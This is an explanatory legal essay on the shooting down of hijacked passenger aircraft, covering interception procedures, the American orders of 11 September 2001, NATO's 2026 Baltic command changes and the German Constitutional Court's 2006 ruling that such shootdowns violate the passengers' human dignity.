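# Shooting Down Hijacked Passenger Aircraft: The Limits of Lawful Sacrifice and of Delegation to Machines

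## What a renegade aircraft is and why it poses a legal problem

A renegade aircraft is a civil aircraft that the authorities believe is controlled by people who mean to crash it as a weapon. Fighters can escort the aircraft, warn its pilot and try to force it onto another course. If that fails, the only option left is to shoot it down, which will almost certainly kill everyone on board, including the innocent occupants (passengers and crew who have no part in the attack). American leaders gave an order to shoot on 11 September 2001. Germany's parliament later included a power to shoot down such aircraft in its Aviation Security Act, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) (the 2006 judgment) declared that power void.

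The term "renegade" comes from NATO. Siciliano's *Governance im luftleeren Raum*, a comparison of German and Italian law, cites a NATO directive whose "Renegade Concept" lists the features of a civil aircraft used as a weapon and gives guidelines for handling the crisis. The German judges described renegades as aircraft that have actually fallen into the hands of attackers. The Bundeswehr's *Airspace Security*, which describes how the German armed forces guard the country's airspace, uses the word more loosely, for any suspected attack of this kind. The attacker's motive can be political, criminal or the product of a disturbed mind.

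The looser use is closer to what happens in practice. On one flight from India to London, the airliner lost radio contact over Romania. Hungarian fighters took off, and their pilots reported that contact was back but that they could not see into the cockpit. Because of the long silence and the hidden cockpit, a NATO operations centre classed the flight as a suspected renegade. German nuclear power plants received a warning and took precautions such as partial evacuation. The airliner kept to its planned course throughout and landed at Heathrow on schedule. Air defenders have to act on an assessment, so an aircraft can be a renegade for their purposes and still be harmless.

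### Hijackings, silent aircraft, intruders and drones

Most hijackers do not intend to crash the plane. The Hague Convention of 1970, quoted in de Luca's *The Nonmilitary Air Threat* (2011), defines the unlawful seizure of an aircraft as taking control of it in flight by force or threat, whatever the purpose. In September 1970, members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine seized several airliners to win the release of prisoners held in Israel. They took some of the planes to the Jordanian desert, let the hostages off and blew up the empty aircraft. Others have hijacked aircraft to escape. In 1993, a young Ethiopian seeking asylum forced a Lufthansa crew to fly to New York, where he surrendered and all 104 people on board survived. Both kinds of hijacker need the plane to land, and those who want to bargain need living hostages. In a renegade attack, the hijackers do not need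 to land because they are using the aircraft itself as a weapon, which de Luca calls a "weapon by purpose". In its early stages, however, a renegade attack can look the same from outside as any other hijacking.

Lost radio contact is far more common than either. The Bundeswehr says German fighters take off about once or twice a month because nobody can reach a civil aircraft by radio, and that the cause can be as simple as a pilot swapping two digits of a frequency. Occasionally a fault looks more like a hijacking. On 13 October 2026, an airliner flying from Corfu to Nuremberg transmitted 7500, the code for a hijacking, while its pilot was out of radio contact. Two Eurofighters accompanied it until it landed safely, and the airline blamed a malfunction in the radio system, according to The News International's *False hijack alert sends German fighter jets scrambling* (2026).

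Launching a fighter does not mean that anyone intends to shoot. In *Intercepts & Shoot Downs*, Costin (2009) counted 67 routine interceptions of suspected hijackings in the United States in the year before the attacks of September 2001. None of the aircraft had actually been hijacked. Costin also recalls the Helios airliner that Greek fighters inspected in 2005, after lack of oxygen had left the crew and passengers unconscious. The plane eventually crashed.

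Interceptions like these are part of air policing, the peacetime task of watching national airspace and sending fighters to identify, escort or divert aircraft. The same fighters also meet foreign military aircraft, which pose a different legal problem. When Russian fighter jets enter Estonian airspace, their pilots are soldiers on a mission for their state, and there are no passengers aboard. The European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* (2025) treats such incursions as a matter of force between states, with a risk of escalation. NATO spent 2026 folding its Air Policing mission into a wider air defence posture, largely because of military intruders and drones.

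Drones also raise the question of whether anyone is on board. NATO defines an unmanned aircraft as one that carries no human operator, according to JAPCC's *The Differences Between Unmanned Aircraft, Drones, Cruise Missiles and Hypersonic Vehicles*. This test doesn't quite fit the problem of innocent lives, since an aircraft might fly itself and still carry passengers. Here, an occupied aircraft is one with at least one person on board, whether or not a pilot is among them. German legislators have recently been considering unoccupied aircraft. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), a government bill to amend the Aviation Security Act, proposed letting the armed forces use weapons against drones when assisting the police.

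### How the category arose

On 11 September 2001, 19 terrorists overpowered the crews of four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed south-east of Pittsburgh, possibly because passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. Schönwald's (2012) international law study, *Der Abschuss von Zivilflugzeugen als ultima ratio zur Abwehr von sogenannten Renegades*, uses "renegade" for this form of attack itself.

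Smaller imitations followed. The Irish Times' *Frankfurt in grip of terror amid plane crash threat* lists two from 2002. A 15-year-old crashed a stolen plane into a bank building in Tampa, Florida. In Milan, a light aircraft hit the Pirelli tower in what the article describes as an apparent copycat crash, killing the pilot and two women who worked in the tower.

On 5 January 2003, a 31-year-old student threatened a pilot with a gun at an airfield near Frankfurt, took a two-seat motor glider and began circling over the city's banking district. He said he would crash into the headquarters of the European Central Bank unless he got a television interview and a telephone call to Baltimore. According to CBS News' *German Hijacking Scare*, he wanted people to remember Judith Resnik, an astronaut who died when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Police cleared the main railway station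 and several skyscrapers. A police helicopter tried to push the glider away from the city while two air force Phantom jets flew overhead. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, it became clear about half an hour after the hijacking began that he was a confused man acting alone. After about two hours in the air, he landed at Frankfurt airport and let the police arrest him. DW's *Terror Scare Pilot Unfit for Trial* (2003) reports that a judge sent him to a psychiatric unit that November.

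The political argument began within days. DW's *Germany Debates Army's Role After Terror Scare* (2003) reports that two military marksmen had been ready to bring the glider down, but the defence minister, Peter Struck, had been unable to give them permission. Struck concluded, "We won't be able to get around amending the constitution". A spokesman for his own party, the liberal opposition and the head of the police union disagreed, because they thought the existing law went far enough. The government set up a National Air Security Centre in 2003, mainly to deal with renegade aircraft. Parliament eventually left the constitution as it was and passed the Aviation Security Act, which took effect in January 2005.

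The Frankfurt incident was a slightly odd trigger for a statute that also covered full airliners. The man was alone in the glider, and the police thought it too small to do much damage to the front of a building. Shooting it down would have killed him and perhaps people under the wreckage, but no hostages.

### The standard case

The problem is harder when the aircraft carries passengers. In the standard case, hijackers have seized an airliner with 150 innocent people aboard and are flying it towards a building with 1,000 people inside. A fighter is alongside, with minutes left to act. If the fighter pilot shoots the airliner down, the 150 die with the hijackers and the 1,000 live. If the pilot holds fire and the hijackers carry out their plan, all 1,150 die. The simplest version assumes that everyone involved knows these facts and that the wreckage will fall on empty ground.

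Flydubai flight 1073 came close to becoming a renegade aircraft on 30 September 2026. During the flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv, the co-pilot stabbed the captain in what Israeli officials called an apparent attempt to crash the plane. Cornwell (2026) reported in *Israeli officials to question co-pilot of flydubai flight, source says* that 174 passengers and crew were on board. In its steepest dive, the aircraft lost more than 16,000 feet in just over 30 seconds. Its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar, was off for nearly half an hour at one point, an Israeli official said in The Straits Times' *Explainer-What do we know about flydubai flight 1073?* (2026).

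The Jerusalem Post's *Israel was prepared to shoot down hijacked flydubai jet to prevent crash* reports, citing two unnamed Israeli sources, that Israel scrambled fighters and was prepared to shoot down the airliner with more than 150 Israelis on board. The defence minister and the prime minister would have made the final decision. They did not have to make it because the captain unlocked the cockpit door, passengers and airline staff overpowered the co-pilot, and two off-duty pilots on board landed the plane at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

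This case only partly matches the standard one. Officials spoke of an attempt to crash the plane, but a co-pilot can want to kill the people on board without having any target on the ground. Someone watching the flight on radar would have had great difficulty telling whether there was such a target.

### Five questions that need separate answers

Lepsius, in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, a commentary on the 2006 judgment, breaks the German dispute into a string of separate issues, among them whether the state may weigh the lives in the plane against those in the target area, and whether its duty to protect citizens might even require the power to shoot. For the standard case it helps to keep five questions apart:

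- May the state kill the innocent occupants at all?
- Who may order it? The candidates include a head of government, a minister, a general and the fighter pilot. In Germany the question also involves the division of powers between the federation and its member states, and the tight limits on using the armed forces at home.
- What must the people deciding know first? They might need to be sure that the hijackers intend a crash, who is on board, and that nobody in the cabin is about to retake the cockpit.
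- How should a criminal court judge the person who fires?
- May a machine take the engagement decision, which is the decision to fire on a particular aircraft, or may it only help a human being to take it?

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Struck's difficulty over Frankfurt was only about who may order a shot, since no innocent occupant was in danger. A country could permit the killing in principle but require more certainty than any real case provides. It could also forbid the killing but decline to punish the pilot who fired.

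### The legal terms

The debate uses largely German vocabulary because the 2006 judgment set its terms, but most of these ideas also exist in some form in other legal systems.

The right to life protects a person's physical existence against the state. Under the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, every human life has equal value. But Parliament can limit the right by passing a statute that allows officials to take a life under strict conditions. Such a statute can allow a police officer to shoot a gunman who is about to kill a hostage.

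As a legal guarantee, human dignity concerns how the state may treat a person, not bearing or self-respect as in everyday speech. German judges apply the object formula, under which the state may not treat anyone as a mere object of its action. The Federal Constitutional Court holds that public authority must not call into question a person's "quality as a conscious subject" or standing as a bearer of rights. Lepsius explains that, unlike the right to life, this guarantee admits no limitation. A statute that violates dignity is unconstitutional however much good it would do, and even a constitutional amendment may not affect the guarantee.

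The state's duty not to kill can conflict with its duty to protect people from attacks by others. It usually has wide freedom in choosing how to protect them. In the standard case, it owes this protection to the 150 people in the aircraft as well as the 1,000 in the building.

Proportionality is the test for measures that restrict a right which has limits. The measure must serve a legitimate aim, be capable of advancing that aim, and be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would be equally effective. The harm it does must also not be out of proportion to the good. If an airliner has lost radio contact and is approaching a city, protecting the people below is a legitimate aim, and shooting the airliner down would advance it if this were an attack. But a fighter can first fly alongside and signal to the pilot, and shooting is not necessary as long as that may work. Anyone applying the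 test would have to compare the harm with the good only if no milder means remained. Dignity is not subject to this test, because it cannot be weighed against anything.

In criminal law, a person accused of a crime may have a justification or an excuse. A justification makes an otherwise criminal act lawful, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence. An excuse leaves the act unlawful but spares the person from punishment, typically because nobody could fairly have expected them to do otherwise. The textbook example is a shipwrecked sailor who pushes another off a plank that can carry only one of them. A government can order a justified act, plan for it and train pilots to carry it out, whereas a court grants an excuse after the event and only to the person on trial. In the 2006 judgment, the judges held that parliament could not make it lawful to shoot down an aircraft with innocent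 people on board. They expressly left open how a criminal court should treat someone who gives the order or fires anyway.

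## From lost contact to the order to fire

On 10 March 2017, NATO suspected that Air India flight 171, on its way from India to London, was a renegade. The alarm was real, although the two German Eurofighters sent to meet the airliner were already flying a practice sortie when they got the task, according to the Bundestag's *Teilevakuierung von Atomkraftwerken infolge eines fehlenden Funkkontakts zu einem Passagierflugzeug* (2017), a printed set of government answers to questions from members of parliament. The Indian aviation regulator, the DGCA, also investigated. Its *Investigation Report on Incident of Communication Failure 'Enroute Air India Flight AI-171'* gives times to the second, which makes the flight a good one to follow from the first missed call.

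### The silence and the launch

Air India 171 made its last routine radio call at 07:45 (all times for this flight are UTC), shortly before it entered Romanian airspace. At 08:00 the captain began a permitted nap in his seat, leaving the first officer to fly and work the radio. The aircraft crossed into Hungary at 08:42 without the required formal handover between controllers. A controller in Budapest called it at 08:44, tried again on the emergency frequency, and told a Kuwaiti airliner to turn because nobody could reach the Air India flight.

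The captain answered just before 08:56. He had woken up, gone to the washroom, come back and seen a fighter through the sunshades on the right-hand window. Then he noticed that both cockpit speakers were off. According to the flight recorder, the crew had transmitted nothing for almost 69 minutes. The DGCA concluded that the first officer had probably switched the speakers off by accident, but the German government told parliament that the crew had dialled a wrong frequency. The German version may have come from the captain's apology to Budapest for perhaps missing a frequency change.

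If every attempt to reach an aircraft from the ground has failed, the watch supervisor at German air traffic control must pass the case to the National Air Security Centre within five minutes, according to the Bundeswehr. The centre is near Uedem, next to Kalkar on the Lower Rhine. Military radar crews must identify every aircraft over Germany within two minutes of detecting it.

NATO normally decides whether to send up fighters. Carli's *NATO Defensive Procedure* says that radar staff report an aircraft if it has no working transponder, is out of radio contact, or has filed no flight plan. The report goes to a Combined Air Operations Centre, a regional NATO headquarters whose commander decides whether to launch. NATO now has three of these centres, at Uedem, at Torrejón in Spain and at Bodø in Norway, which together watch up to 30,000 aircraft movements a day. The responsible centre picks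 the air base closest to the incident, where pilots on alert can take off within minutes.

Many alarms end before fighters take off. The German air force headquarters, Kommando Luftwaffe, counted more than 20 protective flights in 2018 and more than 60 further cases in which it raised the fighters' readiness without launching them. Austria is outside NATO and runs its own interceptions. Its defence minister, Klaudia Tanner, told the upper house of the Austrian Parliament (2024) that aircraft lose contact over Austria about 50 to 60 times a year. Her ministry later reported 19 alert launches for 2025 to the Austrian Parliament.

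### What a fighter can do before it fires

Fighters approach an airliner from behind. The leader moves up on the left, the captain's side, and settles slightly above and ahead, no closer than needed for eye contact. If the radio is dead, the pilots can use signals set out in the international rules of the air. The fighter rocks its wings to tell the airliner to follow, and the airliner rocks its wings to show that its pilot has understood. The fighter circles an airfield with its wheels down to order a landing.

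A fighter pilot first inspects the aircraft visually, and can report its type, its markings, any damage and sometimes who is sitting in the cockpit. Over Hungary, the fighter pilots could not see into the cockpit, perhaps because of the sunshades.

If the crew does not cooperate, the response escalates in steps. *Defending Territorial Integrity in case of Aerial Incursions* (Boeynaems, 2025), a briefing by a legal adviser at the Belgian defence ministry, lists a show of force, an order to turn back or fly a set course, a forced landing, and finally warnings and warning shots. Boeynaems writes that warnings should come before any use of force unless the intruder fires first or there is no time. His list covers all intruders, including military ones. For civil aircraft, he points to Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which requires states to refrain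 from using weapons against them in flight but allows states to order them to land. The article also leaves states' rights under the UN Charter intact, so the ban is not absolute.

Germany's Aviation Security Act allows similar escalating steps. The armed forces may push an aircraft off its course, force it to land, threaten to use weapons and fire warning shots. When members of parliament asked what the fighters could have done if Air India 171 had turned out to be a terrorist attack, the government simply referred them to these provisions. Such measures work on a confused crew or a hijacker who wants to survive, but someone who has already decided to die in a crash has little reason to respond to warning shots.

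### Why command changes hands

At some point in this sequence, an officer may classify the aircraft as a renegade. The German government's test requires both the suspicion of a deliberate crash and the possibility that an especially grave disaster is imminent. NATO's duty controller declared Air India 171 a "suspected renegade" after an hour without contact, and the duty controller at the German air force's operations centre adopted the classification. The crew was back in contact with controllers before the aircraft reached Germany, but the aircraft remained under suspicion.

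The classification changes who gives the fighters their orders. NATO normally commands them because its members place their air defences under it even in peacetime. A paper from the Bundestag's research service describes this "Transfer of Authority", which gives NATO commanders operational command over national radar sites, command posts and alert fighters. In Germany it covers two pairs of Eurofighters, normally at Wittmund in the north and Neuburg in the south. According to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2010), the German government told parliament that both pairs are permanently under NATO but also available for national renegade cases.

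A good reason for this is that an aircraft can cross a country in minutes. Air India 171 crossed Hungary in 15 minutes and Slovakia in nine, according to SKYbrary's *B788, en-route, central Romania, 2017* (2023). If each country had started its own inquiry when the aircraft crossed its border, the aircraft would have left before the inquiry was finished.

NATO usually stays in charge as long as the only problem is lost radio contact. Once a renegade is suspected in German airspace, Germany takes back authority over its fighters in a step called "Revoke Transfer of Authority". The pilots and the controller guiding them from the ground then take their orders from the National Air Security Centre instead of the NATO headquarters, which is also in Uedem. Carli describes the same handover for NATO as a whole but puts it later, when a hijacking is proven rather than suspected.

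The legal reason for the handover is that a hijacking is a crime in progress over one country's territory, not an attack on the alliance by another state. Boeynaems therefore places civil aircraft closer to law enforcement than to defence. That country has sovereignty over its airspace, and what its officials may do to the people on board depends on its constitution. NATO has no criminal code or constitution under which to determine whether a pilot may kill 150 passengers.

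For the same reason, the decision passes from one country to the next as the aircraft crosses borders. Czech fighters escorted Air India 171 to the German border, where a German pair took over, and a Belgian pair met it on the far side of Germany. The German pair escorted it for 58 minutes and then resumed their practice flight. If the suspicion had been correct, the law on whether anyone could shoot the aircraft down might have changed at each border, even though the people on board were the same.

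The federal police informed all the state interior ministries, and 12 nuclear sites received a warning. It was one of six such warnings between 2010 and the spring of 2017. A month after the flight, the German government still did not know how many people had been on board, because the aircraft had taken off and was due to land outside the Schengen area. The Indian report lists 152 passengers and 10 crew. Anyone at Uedem who had wanted to weigh the lives on board against those at risk on the ground would have had to guess how many people were on the aircraft.

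### The American order of 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reported in 2004 that the American procedure in place in 2001 was designed for hijackers who wanted to land. Controllers were to report a hijacking up to the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration, which would ask the Pentagon for a fighter escort. The Pentagon needed approval from the defense secretary's office before it could pass the request to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that guards the continent's airspace. Only the president or the defense secretary could order an airliner shot down.

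That morning, controllers in Boston skipped the chain and telephoned NORAD's north-eastern sector just before 8:38 local time. This gave the military nine minutes' notice before the first aircraft hit the World Trade Center, and less for each of the other three. Two fighters from Massachusetts were airborne at 8:53 but had no target to fly to. Fighters from Langley in Virginia took off at 9:30 and headed out over the Atlantic.

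Vice President Dick Cheney gave the order to engage from a shelter under the White House between 10:10 and 10:15, after a military aide told him that a hostile aircraft was 80 miles from Washington. A few minutes later the aide returned, said the aircraft was 60 miles away and asked again, and Cheney again said yes. Joshua Bolten, a White House official, then suggested that he confirm the order with the president. Cheney called George W. Bush at 10:18, and two minutes later Bush told his press secretary that he had authorised a shoot-down if necessary. Both men remembered settling this in an earlier call, but the Commission found no documentary evidence of that call.

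By then the aircraft, United 93, had already crashed in Pennsylvania, at 10:03. The Secret Service had probably been passing on a projection of its path towards Washington rather than a radar track.

The order reached NORAD's regional staff at 10:31, in a message sent on the instructions of Major General Larry Arnold. It then reached the north-eastern sector, whose commander told the Commission that he had not passed it on because he was unaware of its ramifications. Two officers under him were unsure what the pilots would, or should, do with it. The NORAD pilots over Washington and New York therefore never received an order to shoot, and their instructions were still to identify aircraft by type and tail number.

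Other fighters over Washington had much wider permission to fire. A Secret Service agent relayed instructions by telephone from the White House to Brigadier General David Wherley of the District of Columbia Air National Guard. Wherley took them to mean "weapons free", which leaves the decision to the lead pilot, and he passed this on to the crews who took off from Andrews air base starting at 10:42. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew that these aircraft were in the air.

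If orders had travelled faster, the crew of a medical helicopter could have been killed. At about 10:30 Cheney also authorised an attack on an aircraft reported only a few miles from the White House, which turned out to be that helicopter.

### Who can authorise a shot in the United States now

The president and the defense secretary are still at the top of the American chain of command, but since 2001 they have been able to delegate the authority to order a shootdown to officers. The New York Times reported in late September 2001 that two Air Force generals, one in Florida and one in Alaska, could order a threatening airliner shot down if there was no time to reach the president or other superiors. NORAD has flown patrols and kept fighters on alert ever since under the name Operation Noble Eagle. Its rules of engagement, which set out when pilots may use force, are secret, so the public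 doesn't know which officers hold this authority today or what they must establish before using it.

### The Baltic change of 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighters of their own, so other NATO members have taken turns guarding their airspace since 2004. Until this summer, the government that supplied the jets made the final decision on using lethal force against an intruder. ICDS's *NATO's MIGraine* (2025) explained this arrangement after three Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. Italian jets responded to that incursion, so the Italian government would have made the decision. RFE/RL (2025) reported that the North Atlantic Council, which represents all member governments, set the rules of engagement unanimously, but that governments could add national restrictions.

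NATO's Baltic air policing mission had never opened fire in its 22 years until 19 May 2026, when a Romanian fighter shot down a stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia, as LRT's *NATO fighter jet stationed in Lithuania shoots down drone in Estonia* (2026) reported. A French fighter shot down another over Latvia on 8 June. At the Ankara summit on 7 and 8 July, the allies agreed to turn Baltic air policing into an air defence mission. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in Ankara* (2026) says the change makes "active defensive operations" possible with NATO's full air defence system, which includes ground-based missiles as well as fighters. The change took effect on 1 August, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*. Italian fighters under the new mission shot down a drone over Lithuania in September,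 Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026) reported.

It is less clear who may now give the order. NATO confirms only that its Supreme Allied Commander Europe, an American general, is responsible for conducting air defence. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the main difference was the authority given to that commander and to the pilots, but declined to give details. European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026), which quotes him, reports that shooting down a drone no longer requires political consultation.

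According to Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, the power to engage now belongs to the Supreme Allied Commander and passes down through Uedem to the pilot. It quotes Pevkur as saying that, once a threat is identified and the risk to others cleared, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button". National restrictions can still apply. Großwald's account is a plausible reading of what Pevkur said, but neither NATO nor the Baltic governments have published the delegation itself. According to European Pravda's *ЗМІ* (2026), diplomats had described a more modest change to Politico before the summit, in which the commander would be able to move equipment around the alliance and set its readiness without formal approval.

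None of the public announcements mentions hijacked civil aircraft. They cover drones, missiles and Russian jets, and NATO's description of the new posture refers to "crewed and uncrewed aerial systems" without separating military from civil ones. NATO has not announced that it will stop handing renegade cases to the state below, so it is safest to assume that it still does. This divides authority awkwardly in the Baltic states. If hijackers turned an airliner towards Vilnius, Lithuania would decide whether to shoot it down, but the pilot beside the airliner would be Italian, and Italy could still forbid its pilots to fire.

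## The German judgment of 2006

From January 2005 to February 2006, Germany's Aviation Security Act allowed only the federal defence minister, or the cabinet member standing in, to order a renegade aircraft shot down. No general could give the order, however little time remained. The Federal Constitutional Court then declared this power void on two grounds. The first was that the constitution limited the weapons the armed forces could use within Germany, which parliament could have changed by amendment. The second was that shooting down the aircraft would violate the dignity of the people on board, which no constitutional amendment can permit.

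### What the statute allowed

The government presented its draft in January 2004. According to *Aerial Security Law*, a short note on the case, the government argued that the attacks of September 2001 and the Frankfurt incident had shown a need to settle what the federation and its member states, the Länder, should each do. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 February 2006* (2006), the full English translation of the ruling, reprints most of the text of the relevant provisions, §§ 13 to 15.

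§ 13 allowed the armed forces to support the police in the air if an incident gave reason to expect an "especially grave accident". If the danger concerned one Land, the defence minister decided at that Land's request. If it concerned several, the federal cabinet decided. When time was too short for that, the defence minister could act after consulting the interior minister and get the cabinet's decision afterwards.

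Under §§ 14 and 15, the fighters first had to inspect the aircraft and try to warn and divert it. If that failed, they could take steps short of shooting it down, such as forcing it to land or firing warning shots, and had to choose whichever would probably do the least harm. As a final step, § 14(3) allowed "direct use of armed force" if the circumstances compelled the assumption that someone meant to use the aircraft against human lives, and if force was the only means of averting the imminent danger. Under § 14(4), only the defence minister could give this order. The head of the air force had to inform the minister without delay of any situation that could lead to it.

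§ 14(3) doesn't mention passengers, which left room for disagreement about whether it covered aircraft carrying them. The Greens, then part of the governing coalition, told the court that they had agreed to the provision on the premise that it would not permit the killing of innocent people. The federal government argued both that the strict conditions ruled out shooting at an aircraft with innocent people aboard and that doing so would be constitutional. Most of the Bundestag's representatives conceded at the hearing that the power covered such aircraft, at least in theory. The judges agreed, because the official explanation of the bill referred to the people on board without distinguishing attackers from victims.

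### Who complained

Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the provision, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). The best known of the six was Burkhard Hirsch, a former vice-president of the Bundestag, who also represented the others.

To challenge a German statute directly, people must show that it affects them personally, presently and directly. The six complainants said that they often flew for work and privately, and the judges found that this made it sufficiently likely that the statute affected them. The judges also found that it affected them directly, because they could not reasonably be expected to wait until they were on board an aircraft that the minister had ordered shot down.

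The pilots' union and a cabin crew union supported the complaint, while the Bundestag and the federal government defended the statute. Bavaria and Hesse argued that the federation had no power to pass § 14(3), but they did not agree that dignity absolutely rules out force against a hijacked airliner.

### Military weapons as disaster relief

Under the Basic Law, the federation may use the armed forces for purposes other than defence only where the constitution expressly permits it, and ordinary policing belongs to the Länder. As Lepsius explains, the Länder therefore have to prevent attacks but have no means of shooting down an aircraft, while the federation has the means but generally may not use them at home.

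Some supporters of the act wanted to treat a terrorist attack as a case of defence. The judges refused because the statute described the mission as support for the police. That left Article 35 of the Basic Law, which lets the armed forces help after a natural disaster or an especially grave accident. Parliament had added the relevant clauses in 1968 in response to the Hamburg flood of 1962, when the armed forces helped the city's police with equipment and personnel.

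The judges accepted part of the government's case. They held that a crash can be an "accident" even if someone causes it on purpose, and that the armed forces need not wait for it to happen if it is almost certain. But they rejected the government's argument on weapons. Soldiers who assist the police of a Land are doing police work, so they may use only the kinds of weapon that the Land's law allows its police, which do not include a fighter's guns and missiles.

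The judges also objected to the procedure. Article 35 requires the federal cabinet to decide as a body when a danger crosses Land borders. The statute let the defence minister decide instead when time was short, which the legislature expected in most cases. The judges did not accept urgency as an excuse, reasoning that if the cabinet can hardly ever meet in time, the constitution's procedure for disasters generally does not work for shooting down aircraft.

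These defects made § 14(3) void in every application, even against an aircraft carrying only hijackers. Parliament could cure them by amending Article 35, and the court later relaxed the ban on military weapons in its rulings of 2012 and 2013.

Lepsius points out that the judges could have stopped there, and thinks they went on partly to satisfy public expectations. But they also had a good legal reason. If they had ruled only on the weapons and the procedure, parliament could have changed the constitution and granted the same power again, with the question about the passengers still unanswered.

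Reimer (2006), in *Die Schwäche des Rechtsstaats ist seine Stärke*, goes further and calls the passage on fundamental rights an obiter dictum, a remark that does not affect the outcome. He argues that if rights had been the only problem, the court should have upheld § 14(3) but limited it to aircraft with only attackers aboard. He is probably right that the rights violation alone would not have voided the whole provision. Still, the formal order at the head of the judgment cites the dignity clause alongside the articles on the armed forces, so the judges clearly meant it as a ground of their decision.

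### The argument from dignity

A German statute may permit the state to take a life, so the judges had to explain why this one could not. They held that any law limiting the right to life must itself respect human dignity, because life is the "vital basis" of dignity. From there the argument runs as follows:

1. The innocent occupants have lost control over what happens to them. They can't get away from the hijackers, and they can't get out of the way of a missile.
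2. A state that shoots down the aircraft kills them in order to save other people.
3. In doing so, the state decides on its own whether they live and treats them as mere objects of its rescue operation. It denies them the value that every person has for his or her own sake.
4. This violates their dignity, and dignity may not be weighed against anything.
5. Parliament therefore may not pass a statute that authorises the shot or classes it as lawful.

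Because the judgment does not weigh lives against each other, the number of people on the ground makes no difference. The answer is the same for 150 passengers and a building with 1,000 people in it as for one passenger and a full football stadium. The judges added that a minister would rarely have reliable facts to go on. Critics have mostly attacked the idea that the state uses the passengers as a means, because nobody on the ground gains anything from their being on the plane.

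The court's ruling concerns what parliament may authorise. In Lepsius's reading, the court denied parliament the right to make "tragic choices", so anyone who decides to shoot must do so without legal backing.

Lepsius and Reimer disagree about which right decides the case. Lepsius thinks the judges didn't need the right to life, since treating people as objects is unconstitutional in itself. He sees the ruling as an unannounced retreat from the court's first abortion decision (1975), which had tied dignity to life. Reimer thinks the right to life would have been enough in a symmetrical case, where the facts are certain and the shot would kill as many people as it saved.

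If the judges had relied on the right to life alone, they would have had to test whether shooting down the plane was proportionate, and defenders of the statute could have argued that saving 1,000 people outweighs killing 150. The judges also relied on human dignity, which rules out that argument but makes the judgment depend heavily on whether it is right to say that the passengers become "objects".

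### Where the object formula comes from

German lawyers usually trace the object formula to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat humanity merely as a means but always also as an end. *La dignité de la personne humaine dans la jurisprudence de la Cour* (Jouanjan, 2014) follows the idea through two post-war jurists. Josef Wintrich set it out in 1952, and Günter Dürig drew on him in a 1958 commentary on the Basic Law that made it the standard reading. On Dürig's definition, someone violates dignity by degrading a particular human being "to an object, to a mere means, to a replaceable quantity". The last phrase fits a minister's comparison of 150 deaths with 1,000 fairly well.

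The judgment's link to Kant is looser than lawyers tend to assume. Von der Pfordten (2009), in *On the Dignity of Man in Kant*, argues that Kant's *Groundwork* of 1785 attaches dignity to the idea of a kingdom of ends, a community whose members all make the moral laws they live under, rather than to the formula about means and ends. This distinction matters more to philosophers than to the court, which relied on its own earlier decisions.

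They cited three earlier decisions in particular. In 1969 the court used the formula in a case about the microcensus, a compulsory household survey. In a 1970 wiretapping case, it added the qualification that the treatment must call into question a person's quality as a subject, and that whether it does so depends on the situation. In 1977, ruling on life imprisonment, the court held that the state may not make a person its mere tool.

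The qualification was necessary because the formula alone covers too many cases. In *Große Würde, kleine Münze* (2001), an essay for the newspaper FAZ, the constitutional lawyer Horst Dreier asked whether ordinary political and social life does not unavoidably make objects of people. A tax office, for instance, handles taxpayers as items in a procedure, and nobody thinks this violates their dignity. Dreier also found Dürig's definition circular because it explains a violation of dignity as a degradation.

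The resulting test is flexible about what counts as a violation but rigid about the consequences. Lepsius worries about this in the court's use of dignity generally. *Zum Menschenwürdesatz des Grundgesetzes* (2017) is much more hostile and condemns the detailed rules that judges have drawn from the dignity clause as dictates they had no authority to issue. The formula has survived such criticism. Durner's *Staatsrecht II*, a set of lecture slides for law students, still presents it as the court's test and notes that the court identifies particular violations instead of defining dignity in the abstract.

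The judges objected to the combination of the passengers' helplessness and the state's deliberate decision to kill them for the sake of others. Helplessness alone is not enough, since patients under anaesthetic are also helpless, and a surgeon who operates to save them is not treating them as objects.

### The defences the judges rejected

The judges considered five ways of defending the statute:

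- **Consent.** Passengers accept the risk when they board. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- **Doomed anyway.** The passengers will die in any case. The judges replied that dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live.
- **Part of the weapon.** The passengers now belong to the thing that threatens others. For the judges, this amounted to openly regarding the victims as things.
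- **A duty to sacrifice oneself.** Citizens may owe their lives to the community if its survival is at stake. The judges found that § 14(3) had nothing to do with attacks of that kind.
- **The duty to protect.** The state must save the people on the ground.

The duty to protect was the most serious of these for constitutional law, because the judges agreed that it exists. They derived it from the dignity clause, which obliges the state both to respect human dignity and to protect it. The federal government argued that the passengers' right not to be killed by the state has no automatic priority over the right of the people below to be saved from the hijackers. On this view, when the two rights conflict, parliament has to choose, and may choose to save those who can still be saved.

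The judges conceded that the state, though usually free to choose how it protects people, may have only one effective means left. Even then, the constitution must allow that means, and it does not allow the state to shoot down an aircraft with passengers aboard. Under § 14(3), the state would also withhold protection from the passengers and kill them itself.

This answer rests on the difference between refraining from killing and rescuing. The state can always refrain from killing anyone. If the minister holds fire in the standard case, the state has killed none of the 1,150 people, although the hijackers kill them all. But the state cannot always rescue everybody, and a duty to rescue doesn't by itself determine which act would fulfil it. The state might lock cockpit doors, search luggage, clear the building or send fighters to turn the aircraft away.

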